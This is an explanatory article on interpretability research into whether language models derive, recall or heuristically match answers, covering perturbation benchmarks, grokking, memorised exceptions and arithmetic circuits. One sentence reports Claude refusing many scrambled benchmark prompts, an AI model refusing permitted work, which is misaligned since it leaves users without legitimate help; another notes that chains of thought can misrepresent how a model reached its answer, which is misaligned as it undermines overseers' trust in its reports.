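# Internal signatures of reasoning, recall and heuristic matching in language models

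## What an internal sign of reasoning would be

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It answers a question one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the same procedure whether the question asks for a capital city or the proof of a theorem. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, have tried to find out whether the internal activity differs between working out an answer and only recalling one. A signature of the process would be a measurable property of the network that indicates which of these happened. Developers could use it to check whether a high test score reflects ability or earlier exposure to the test, and perhaps whether a model's written explanation matches how it reached its answer.

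### Derived, remembered or guessed

Suppose three models all answer 85 to the question 47 + 38. The first adds 7 and 8, keeps the 5, and carries the 1 to add to the 4 and the 3. The second reproduces the line "47 + 38 = 85" from its training data. The third has no method for addition, only rules of thumb: a number in the forties plus a number in the thirties usually comes to the seventies or eighties, large final digits push the total up, and numbers ending in 7 and 8 have a sum ending in 5. The answer alone doesn't show which model produced it. Any difference to be found is in the weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, or in the activations, which are the numbers the network computes for each question.

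Inference here means computing an answer through intermediate results that the answer causally depends on, such as the carried 1 when adding numbers by hand. The definition requires causal dependence because a network can compute a carry without using it. Retrieval means producing an answer stored from training without deriving it from the question's premises. Heuristic matching means reaching an answer through cues or partial rules that usually work but are not a general method.

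There are no sharp boundaries between these three kinds of process. Column addition relies on remembered facts such as 7 + 8 = 15, so even a textbook derivation contains some retrieval. A set of rules of thumb large enough to cover every case differs little from a method. Questions also vary in what they require. Naming the capital of the USA requires no derivation, while writing a short computer program takes both remembered commands and some planning. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, accordingly treat reasoning and memorisation as the two ends of a scale and place coding problems near the middle. So a signature may well come in degrees, and one answer may mix several processes from step to step.

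### What "memorisation" means

Memorisation is a looser term than retrieval, and researchers use it for quite different findings. In work on privacy and copyright, it means verbatim recitation, where a model given the opening of a passage produces the rest word for word. Elsewhere it means dependence on a particular training example, tested counterfactually by how the model's answer would change if that example had been missing from the training data. In work on reasoning, it mostly means failure under a perturbation test, in which the model no longer solves a problem after a researcher changes its numbers, names or premises. Hong and colleagues describe all three usages and adopt the third.

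Each of these findings can occur without the others. A model can recite a textbook problem and also be able to solve it. Its answer can depend on one web page without repeating any sentence from that page. It can also fail an altered problem for reasons unrelated to memory, such as the new numbers being larger and harder to multiply.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. With extended reasoning switched off, nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered versions. People solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the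 altered versions. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked for the rest verbatim. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76).

The same stored text improves accuracy on riddles it fits and reduces it on riddles it doesn't, which is about the strongest evidence of retrieval that outputs alone can give. However, this is a statistical pattern over many riddles. The models also got about half of the twins right, and the process behind any one of those answers remains unknown.

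### GSM-Symbolic and its aftermath

The most often cited perturbation test is now of historical interest. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. Filling each template 50 times gave 50 sets of 100 problems that need the same steps as the originals. The paper tested 25 models on these sets. Scores mostly fell, more when the numbers changed than when only the names did, and they varied from set to set. For Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, the best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. One suspected cause was contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data.

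The hardest variant from Mirzadeh and colleagues, GSM-NoOp, added a clause to each maths problem that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, and by over 65% for Phi-3-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were instead replicating solution steps from their training data.

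This claim about the models' process rested entirely on their outputs, and later work has found other explanations for much of the drop. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only 8 of the 20 showed a significant change. The altered problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight. Microsoft's Phi-2 showed no drop when it wrote its solution as Python code and left the calculation to a computer, which suggests that the weakness was in arithmetic rather than in working out how to solve the problem. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find was patterns learnt in training. They describe all these diagnoses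 as hypotheses that only methods for looking inside the network could confirm.

The kiwi result is also in doubt. Apple, where most of the original team worked, never released the GSM-NoOp problems, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a rerun posted on the forum LessWrong, built a substitute set of 945 and tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on it. Accuracy dropped on the full set, as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then audited the added clauses and rejected every one that a sensible solver might take into account. On the 117 problems that remained, the drop was between 0 and 2 points. The case for filtering is good, since a solver could reasonably assume that a problem mentions small fruit because they should not count. But the filter is severe and an AI model applied it, so it may have discarded exactly the clauses that confuse AI models. A second auditor kept 36% of the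 problems instead of 12%, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero.

Models from 2025 lose little accuracy on the plain templates. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on the 100 original questions with scores on their altered versions. Scores fell by 0.86 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.28 for GPT-5, 2.18 for o3 and 5.20 for GPT-5.1, with the two GPT-5 models at medium reasoning effort. All four still solve more than 90% of the altered problems. With only 100 originals, one question is worth a full point, so the smaller drops are almost meaningless. Rewriting the story around the numbers lowered the scores of 14 models by 4.0 points on average, but Singh and colleagues had filtered that set to favour problems on which three other models disagreed. Without the filter, the drop was 2.3 points.

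They also found what looks like retrieval in the models' answers. A GSM8K problem mixes grape drink with a peach drink that is four-sixths water. One rewritten version accidentally made the peach drink 60% water, and models still gave the original answer of 14 litres instead of the correct 13.4.

Other tests give similar results for the stronger models, with exceptions. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled competition problems in 13 reversible ways, such as spelling every word backwards, and told the models how to undo the scrambling. The leading closed models did well, apart from Claude, which refused many of the scrambled prompts. Among open models, the average loss of accuracy reached 54%. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made unanswerable versions of the GSM-Symbolic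 questions and found that four smaller or older models tended to calculate an answer even when the premise was impossible.

Passing a perturbation test is evidence that a model isn't reciting whole solutions. It is much weaker evidence that the model isn't using heuristics, because a model with a broad enough set of heuristics would also pass.

### Proofs, sceptics and believers

In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* starts from this result. Nobody had written the solution down before, so recitation cannot explain everything these models produce. But the proof does not show how a model reached any given answer. A new proof can combine remembered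 techniques, and a model that can derive new mathematics may still answer 47 + 38 from memory.

Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI planning researcher at Arizona State University, accepts the achievement but disputes the usual explanation. His working hypothesis is that models do what he calls "approximate retrieval", a process between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer, works by making the model more likely to retrieve a good continuation, and it need not describe any reasoning. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute worries about models that are right for the wrong reasons, because a correct answer is then a weaker reason to trust the next one.

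Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks the model reasons as a human would. He says the unit distance proof came from the model's own chain of thought, without software to check the steps, and that Apple's earlier sceptical results reflected a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. The best argument for his view is the length of the proofs that models can now complete. A long proof fails if one step fails, and it is hard to see how loose association could get every step right.

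Part of this dispute is about what "reasoning" means. The rest is a factual question about whether answers depend on intermediate results inside the network. The text a model writes is a poor guide to that, because chains of thought can mislead about how the model got its answer, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought behind its proof and keeps the workings of its models secret, so most outside researchers work on smaller models with public weights.

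### Looking inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the position after the equals sign can receive something from the 47 and the 38. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms what has arrived at that position. Both parts add their output to the running vector instead of replacing it. In symbols,

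hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where hₗ is the vector after layer l, and aₗ and mₗ are the contributions of that layer's attention and MLP. This running vector is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts it into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

Several tools read a network's activations without changing them. A probe is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries, that researchers train to detect a property such as whether an addition needs a carry. They usually evaluate it by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The logit lens treats the residual stream at a middle layer as if it were the final one, which shows the token the model ranks highest at that depth. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct activations from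 a few active features out of a very large set, each meant to represent one concept. Researchers can use features like these to draw an attribution graph, which shows how the features influenced one another and a particular output.

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so researchers also intervene on the model. In ablation, they remove or zero a component and record what the model can no longer do. They can also ablate a direction. If r is a vector of length one, replacing the residual stream vector h with h − (r·h)r removes the part of h along r and leaves the rest unchanged. Steering instead adds a multiple of r to h.

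Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a researcher suspects that one spot in the network holds the carry for 47 + 38. She runs the model on 41 + 38, which needs no carry, and copies the activation at that spot into the original run. If the model adds column by column and the spot does hold the carry, the answer should change from 85 to 75. If the model had looked up the whole sum, there would be no reason to expect 75. Researchers call a subset of components a circuit when experiments like this show that it carries out some behaviour.

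### Four questions for a proposed signature

1. How did the researchers know which process was at work? A probe learns from labelled examples, and somebody has to supply the labels. In a small network that has learnt a single task, it is sometimes possible to work out the whole algorithm from the weights. In large models the label usually comes from the type of question. Hong and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4o rate exam questions from 0 to 1 by how much reasoning each one requires. Such a rating describes the question. It cannot rule out that the model had the answer to a hard calculation in memory.

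2. Does a surface baseline do as well? This is a classifier that sees only the prompt's words or its length. Arithmetic questions contain digits and questions about capitals contain the names of countries, so word counts alone would separate the two groups nearly perfectly. A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 on that comparison may have detected digits.

3. Does intervening on the signal change behaviour? It should change it in the way the supposed process predicts. Damage to almost any busy part of a network lowers its scores, so a fall in accuracy after ablation is weak evidence taken alone. A switch from 85 to 75 is much stronger, because only a dropped carry would produce that error.

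4. Does the signal transfer to other tasks and other models? A probe that separates derived sums from remembered ones and then fails on logic puzzles has found something about sums. Transfer between models needs care as well. Two networks can keep the same information along different directions, so a researcher usually has to fit the probe again for each model, and what carries over is then the recipe for finding the signal. For a closed model, only the developer can run the test.

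## Memorised and general solutions in small networks

Researchers can most easily establish how a network gets its answers when they have trained it themselves on a task with a known rule. They can list every example in its training data and test it on the rest. Most of this research uses arithmetic. If researchers plant a wrong answer in the training data, a network that reproduces it must have memorised it, because the answer doesn't follow from the rule.

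### Grokking

Addition modulo 113 uses the numbers 0 to 112 and starts again from zero when a sum reaches 113, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer on 30% of them and kept the rest for testing.

The network soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on unseen test questions, as a table of stored answers would. Training continued on the same examples, and after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy on the test questions rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 and named it grokking.

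A table of stored answers can't solve unseen sums, so the network must have had a more general method by the end of training. Nanda and colleagues identified this method by analysing the network's weights.

### Addition by rotation

The network represents each number a as an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores this angle as cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding b increases the angle by wb. Adding 113 makes k complete turns, so the wrap-around at 113 needs no separate handling.

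The network's attention and MLP combine the two angles using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output weights then compare the result with every candidate answer c from 0 to 112:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. That happens when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which is true only of the correct answer. The score for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over several frequencies. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

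For 100 + 50, the candidate 37 gives a + b − c = 113, so all five cosines equal 1. The table compares 37 with two wrong candidates, weighting the five frequencies equally for simplicity.

| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

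One frequency isn't enough to identify the correct answer. At k = 14, the candidate 45 has a cosine of 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer, but the other frequencies bring its total well below 5.

The evidence that the network works this way is unusually complete. Of its 512 MLP neurons, 433 follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The weighted sum of cosines explains 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with this sum, the loss, the measure of error that training tries to minimise, fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, presumably because the sum leaves out leftover noise. When they removed the ten directions that carry the five frequencies (one sine and one cosine each) from the MLP's output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

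### Restricted and excluded loss

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to look for traces of it earlier in training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five key frequencies and a constant. It falls as the general method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing only those five frequencies from the output. It stays low as long as the network can answer from memory, because a memorised table is spread over many frequencies and removing five barely affects it.

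The network was memorising during the first 1,400 epochs. Training loss and excluded loss fell together, while restricted loss stayed high. From then until about epoch 9,400, a phase Nanda and colleagues call circuit formation, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The training answers increasingly depended on the rotation method, although ordinary training and test loss hardly changed. Test loss dropped suddenly in the last phase, cleanup, which ended around epoch 14,000. The researchers attribute the drop to weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. The rotation circuit needs smaller weights than the memorised table, so the penalty favours removing the table. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, their networks didn't grok.

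For thousands of epochs, the network answered test sums as if it had only memorised its training data, while a general method was already forming inside it. The two losses revealed this, which testing its answers on unseen sums could not have done. They are signatures in the full sense because they follow from a known algorithm and ablation confirms that the answers depend on that algorithm. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly isolates the trigonometric part of the output and treats memorising and generalising circuits as the two kinds that matter for the loss.

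The measures don't transfer easily, however. A researcher has to know the trained network's frequencies before looking for them earlier in training, and different networks may solve the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which changes to the training settings led to different circuits for modular addition.

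Networks also grok multiplication modulo a prime, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that they again do addition by rotation. Researchers had concluded that the method was different and harder to interpret, because the same Fourier analysis found a jumble of all frequencies. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of one suitable base, so multiplying numbers means adding exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, the jumble resolved into a few clean frequencies. A failure to find a signature may therefore mean only that nobody has used the right coordinates.

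### A rule and its exceptions in one network

A grokked network discards most of what it memorised. Large language models keep facts and exceptions alongside general rules, so a small network that must both memorise and generalise is a closer comparison. Researchers produce one by replacing some of the training answers with random wrong ones.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained two-layer networks on half of all modular sums, with 35% of the training answers wrong. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, a network learned the wrong answers and still solved nearly all unseen sums. This network used separate sets of neurons for the rule and the exceptions. The researchers measured how periodic each neuron was by how strongly a single frequency dominated its weights. Removing the least periodic neurons made the network reproduce fewer of the wrong answers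 but barely affected its accuracy on unseen sums, and removing the most periodic ones had the opposite effect.

Memorised answers and the general rule don't always occupy separate neurons. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained a network on sums with up to 80% of the answers wrong. The network did poorly on unseen sums, but its accuracy became nearly perfect when they kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. It had learned the rule, but the memorised answers were masking it. Selecting whole neurons, as Doshi and colleagues had done, helped much less because most neurons took part in both. The two studies used different activation functions and different amounts of noise, and either could explain the disagreement. A search for "memory neurons" may therefore fail even in a network whose rule and memories can be separated by frequency.

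### Wrong answers that depend on right ones

In both of those studies, the network could in principle have stored a wrong answer without using the rule. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks do this on two tasks with visible intermediate results.

The first task was adding two numbers between 1000 and 4999. A four-layer transformer learned from 40,000 sums, 5% of which had a wrong answer that differed from the correct one in every digit. The second task used invented people and relationships. An eight-layer transformer read statements such as "Adam's mentor is Drew" and "Drew has a crush on Helen", and learned to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To derive the answer, the model has to find Drew first, whom Du and colleagues call the bridge entity. There were 6,400 training questions, again with some wrong answers, and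 1,600 test questions.

Both networks learned the rule before they learned the exceptions. By step 4,000, the addition network correctly answered nearly all the sums that had wrong answers in its training data, though it had never seen the correct ones. After about step 5,000, it began to give the wrong answers it had been trained on. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all of them and still solved unseen sums.

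The correct answers remained detectable inside the network. Du and colleagues applied the logit lens to the first digit of the answer. After layer 2, it showed the correct digit for about 50% of the memorised sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. One layer later, it showed the correct digit for about 0% and the memorised digit for about 100%. In the relationship task, a probe at layer 5 recovered the correct person for more than 30% of the memorised questions, compared with 5% by guessing. Adding the two leading digits and ignoring any carry also gets the first digit of a sum right about half the time, so the lens result shows that the network had computed at least a rough version of the correct sum, but doesn't prove that it had finished the addition.

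Du and colleagues also intervened on the relationship network by removing the directions in the residual stream from which a probe could read the bridge entity. As expected, this sharply lowered the probability of the correct answer on unseen questions. It also lowered the probability of memorised wrong answers, by less but still substantially, with the largest drop at layer 2. The network's recall therefore depended partly on information about the bridge entity, even though a stored answer to the question about Adam doesn't require knowing that the mentor is Drew.

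They also extracted a circuit for each behaviour and found that the circuit for unseen questions lay largely inside the circuit for memorised answers. The overlap is weaker evidence in the addition task, because the memorisation circuit there includes a very large share of the network's connections and would overlap with almost any other circuit.

In the addition network, memorisation can be seen in single neurons. Before memorisation, many neurons act as heuristics. One is active when the sum falls between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. The training data contained the false equation 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the correct sum is 7564). After memorisation, the neuron still responded to the same two ranges, but its activation for this sum had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, which removed part of the support for an answer beginning with 7. Du and colleagues call such local exceptions outlier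 heuristics. Many of these small shifts together produce the wrong answer. When the researchers replaced MLP activations with those from before memorisation, recall of the wrong answers fell sharply and performance on unseen sums barely changed.

These results make it harder to distinguish inference from retrieval. The wrong answer about Adam is memorised, since no derivation leads to it, yet it depends causally on an intermediate result of the derivation. Finding the bridge entity inside a model, or even showing that the answer depends on it, therefore does not show that the model derived its answer. A better test is to swap in a different intermediate result, as in the earlier carry example.

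### Which comes first

Whether a network memorises or generalises first evidently depends on the task and on how training is set up. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained memorised first, while the networks in *Reason to Rote* generalised first. Liu and Lu found that wrong answers were learned slightly faster than correct ones at the very start of training. Some researchers have nevertheless used the order of learning as evidence of how a language model learns.

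In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) followed GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model, through its training to test whether it learns about single verbs and generalises from them, or learns about whole classes of verbs from the start. In English, a recipient usually follows "give … to the", and a place usually follows "go … to the". At each checkpoint, they measured how much the model's next-word predictions differed between verbs. Predictions for verbs like *give* diverged from those for verbs like *go* about 50 training steps before predictions began to differ between verbs within each class. For two other classes, the two changes came at the same time. A simple learner that only counted words showed differences between individual verbs first. Jian and Manning concluded that the language model learns through abstraction.

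Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, replied with simulated learners that can't abstract. Each one keeps a separate word count for every verb and passes no information between verbs. Its estimate of the probability that word t follows a given verb is

P(t) = (count of t + k) / (n + kV)

where n is the number of words seen after that verb, V is the vocabulary size, here 1,000, and k sets how much evidence the learner needs before it moves away from treating all words alike. Suppose a word has appeared once in ten observations. With k = 0.001 the learner gives it a probability of about 0.09, and with k = 1 about 0.002.

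This setting alone reversed the order of learning. With k at 0.1 or below, the learner picked up individual differences first in 98% to 99% of runs. At k = 0.5, the two orders were equally common. At k = 1, it picked up class differences first in 70% of runs and individual differences first in 17%. A noiseless version of the learner picked up class differences first in 85% of runs.

This happens because different tests detect the two events. A network passes the test for classes as soon as verbs differ more across classes than within them, however small the differences are. It passes the test for individual verbs only when the average difference exceeds a fixed size. A network that starts with tiny differences everywhere therefore tends to pass the test for classes first.

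Houghton and Kapatsinski's objection to using the order of learning as evidence seems right. Jian and Manning did include a memorising baseline, which many studies lack, but they tried it with only one amount of smoothing. Houghton and Kapatsinski don't claim that GPT-2 memorises. Their simulated word distributions are artificial, so they can't say which value of k would correspond to a real model. They also didn't simulate Jian and Manning's other finding, that GPT-2 acquires different constructions abruptly and in a fixed sequence.

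### Training data and the use of written steps

The experiments so far concern answers produced in one go. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) consider models that write out their working. They argue that the form of the training data determines how much the answer depends on that working, and describe stepwise reasoning and pattern recognition as two ends of a spectrum.

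If each token in a solution depends only on the last c tokens, every solution is a path through a de Bruijn graph, a network of short contexts in which each link adds one token and drops the oldest. A model that has learned every link can combine them into solutions it has never seen, much as someone who knows every street in a town can drive a new route. Nadgir and colleagues prove that the number of random solutions needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the paths is at most the number of links divided by ε. They also prove that there can be vanishingly few links compared with paths, and that short solutions can be enough to cover every link. In their experiments, transformers learned more than 95% of the paths after training on as little as a hundred-billionth of them.

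If each token depends on a long stretch of earlier text, there are far too many contexts to learn this way, and the model has to rely on overall resemblance to its training examples. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on worked solutions to equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. All the solutions listed the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides". Some also restated the current equation after every operation, so the next step could be worked out without the earlier ones, while others never restated it.

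The model solved 97.3% of new problems when it restated the equations and 58.7% when it did not, only slightly more than the 56.4% solved by a model trained to give the answer without working. Of the model's correct answers, 16.6% followed incorrect working when it never restated the equation, and none did when it restated the equation every time.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Nadgir and colleagues inserted an equation from a different problem into a partly solved one. Models trained to frequently restate the equation tended to ignore the earlier working and solve the inserted equation correctly, as expected if their answers depend on the last written state. The same dependence makes them fragile. When the researchers replaced each operation with a random one 20% of the time, the model that restated every equation gave 333 correct answers, compared with 473 for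 the model that never did.

These experiments show convincingly when an answer depends on written steps, but less convincingly what a model does in other cases. Nadgir and colleagues attribute those cases to pattern recognition, but they didn't look inside the models. A model can also carry out intermediate steps in its layers without writing them down, as the relationship network did when it found Drew.

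They then tested two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, without retraining them. The models could see only the question and their most recent tokens, about a tenth of the average length of their working. Both kept roughly 90% of their accuracy on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and 80% on harder competition mathematics. On graduate-level science questions, the smaller model kept 65% and the larger 80%. When the 14B model saw a random selection of earlier tokens instead, its accuracy fell almost to zero on both mathematics tests. Much of the working in these models is therefore local enough for stepwise reasoning, though a single step could still be remembered.

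### From small networks to large ones

Grokking is hard to define in a large language model because the model trains on most of its text about once, while a small network trains on the same few thousand examples thousands of times. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for it in ten training checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a text as memorised once the model's loss on it had become low and stayed low, and compared the timing with scores on related test questions. Scores often rose well after the loss had levelled off, but at different times for different kinds of text, so there was no single moment of grokking for the whole model.

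Low loss is much weaker evidence of memorisation than a stored wrong answer because a model can predict a text well without having seen it, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They also matched training texts to test questions by similarity, so the delay doesn't show that memorising those texts led to the later improvement. Small networks also don't always generalise after a delay. *Too Big to Think* (2025) trained a transformer with about 10 million parameters for 1.5 million steps. The model reached about 98% on familiar kinds of sums but never solved any of 40 held-out ones.

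Of the results from small networks, counterexamples carry over best to large models, because they don't require the two to work alike. If a four-layer network can compute part of a correct sum and then output a memorised wrong one, then finding a correct sum inside a large model doesn't by itself prove that the model used it to answer.

Positive findings need to be rechecked at each scale. Du and colleagues did this to a limited extent by training a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 network from random weights on their addition task. The correct digit again appeared in earlier layers and the memorised one in later layers, but this network had learned only sums. Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis took much manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. Large language models also have periodic features for numbers, but they learned arithmetic alongside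 everything else in ordinary text and may use those features differently.

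## How large language models do arithmetic

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, alongside everything else. Researchers have given three explanations of how a model answers a short sum without writing out intermediate steps. It may apply many rules of thumb. It may rotate numbers, as the small network did for addition modulo 113. Or it may estimate the size of the answer, work out the last digit separately, and combine the two. The explanations come from studies that used different tools and partly different models, and they overlap more than the papers' titles suggest.

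### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with each number small enough to be a single token. They were looking for the circuit behind correct answers, so they kept only problems that the model got right.

The researchers found the circuit by patching in the output of one attention head or MLP at a time from another sum, such as 21 + 17. A component mattered if patching it made the original answer, 158, less likely and 38 more likely. Few attention heads mattered. In Llama3-8B, three of them serve all four operations, and each copies one item (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the position of the equals sign. The MLPs at that position then produce the answer, starting at about layer 16 of 32. Before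 that layer, a probe couldn't reliably read the answer from the activations. When the researchers set everything outside the circuit to average values, the circuit retained 96% of the model's performance by their measure.

Each neuron in an MLP computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to it. Together the neurons add this much to the score of a candidate answer c:

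Σₙ hₙ sₙ(c)

Here hₙ is the activation of neuron n, and sₙ(c) is how strongly that neuron's fixed vector promotes c. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce correct answers.

When Nikankin and colleagues plotted these neurons' activations for every pair of numbers, most showed a simple pattern. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, for example when the first number is even, or to particular digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. Some are active when the two numbers are equal. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often pass information to later layers instead of raising an answer's score. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

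Several rules together can pick out 158 even though none does alone. Suppose three neurons are active: one for results from 150 to 180, one for results ending in 8, and one for results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy the first two rules, and of these only 158 satisfies the third. The model doesn't need to apply the rules in order, because each neuron separately raises the scores of the numbers that fit its rule. The number 158 scores highest because it fits all three. A real sum involves many more neurons, with uneven and imperfect patterns.

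Nikankin and colleagues tested this account with two ablations. They first removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on sums covered by the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. The model still solved most of the covered sums, as expected if several rules contribute to each answer. Then, for each sum, they identified the rules that should apply and removed neurons belonging to those rules. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

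These ablations are better evidence than a general drop in scores would be, because the rules predicted which sums the model would get wrong. The account explains the model's natural mistakes less well. Sums that the model got wrong had more applicable neurons than sums it got right, and the neurons' total support for the correct answer was only slightly lower.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a combination of many memorised rules, rather than a robust algorithm or a memory of individual sums. They acknowledge that they chose the categories of rule themselves, and that a model which splits numbers into single digits might work differently.

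### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In the residual stream, the vector for a number a has one part that grows steadily with a and other parts that repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

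h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100]

The matrix C maps these nine quantities into the model's much larger activation space. A straight line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix.

On this account, the model adds by turning each circle, as in the small network that Nanda and colleagues analysed. That network used whatever frequencies it happened to learn, while these periods suit decimal numbers. For 36 + 59, the positions on the four circles are:

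| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | It is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | Its last two digits are 95 |

An exact reading of the circle with period 100 would give a number's last two digits, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The circles with shorter periods separate neighbours more clearly, and the straight part of the helix can distinguish 95 from 195.

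To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, then patched in a vector for the right one. The real activation raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34 at the most effective layer. A helix approximation of that activation, which uses nine quantities, raised it by 7.21. Principal component analysis with nine components raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial of the same size by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Removing the helix from the activations damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

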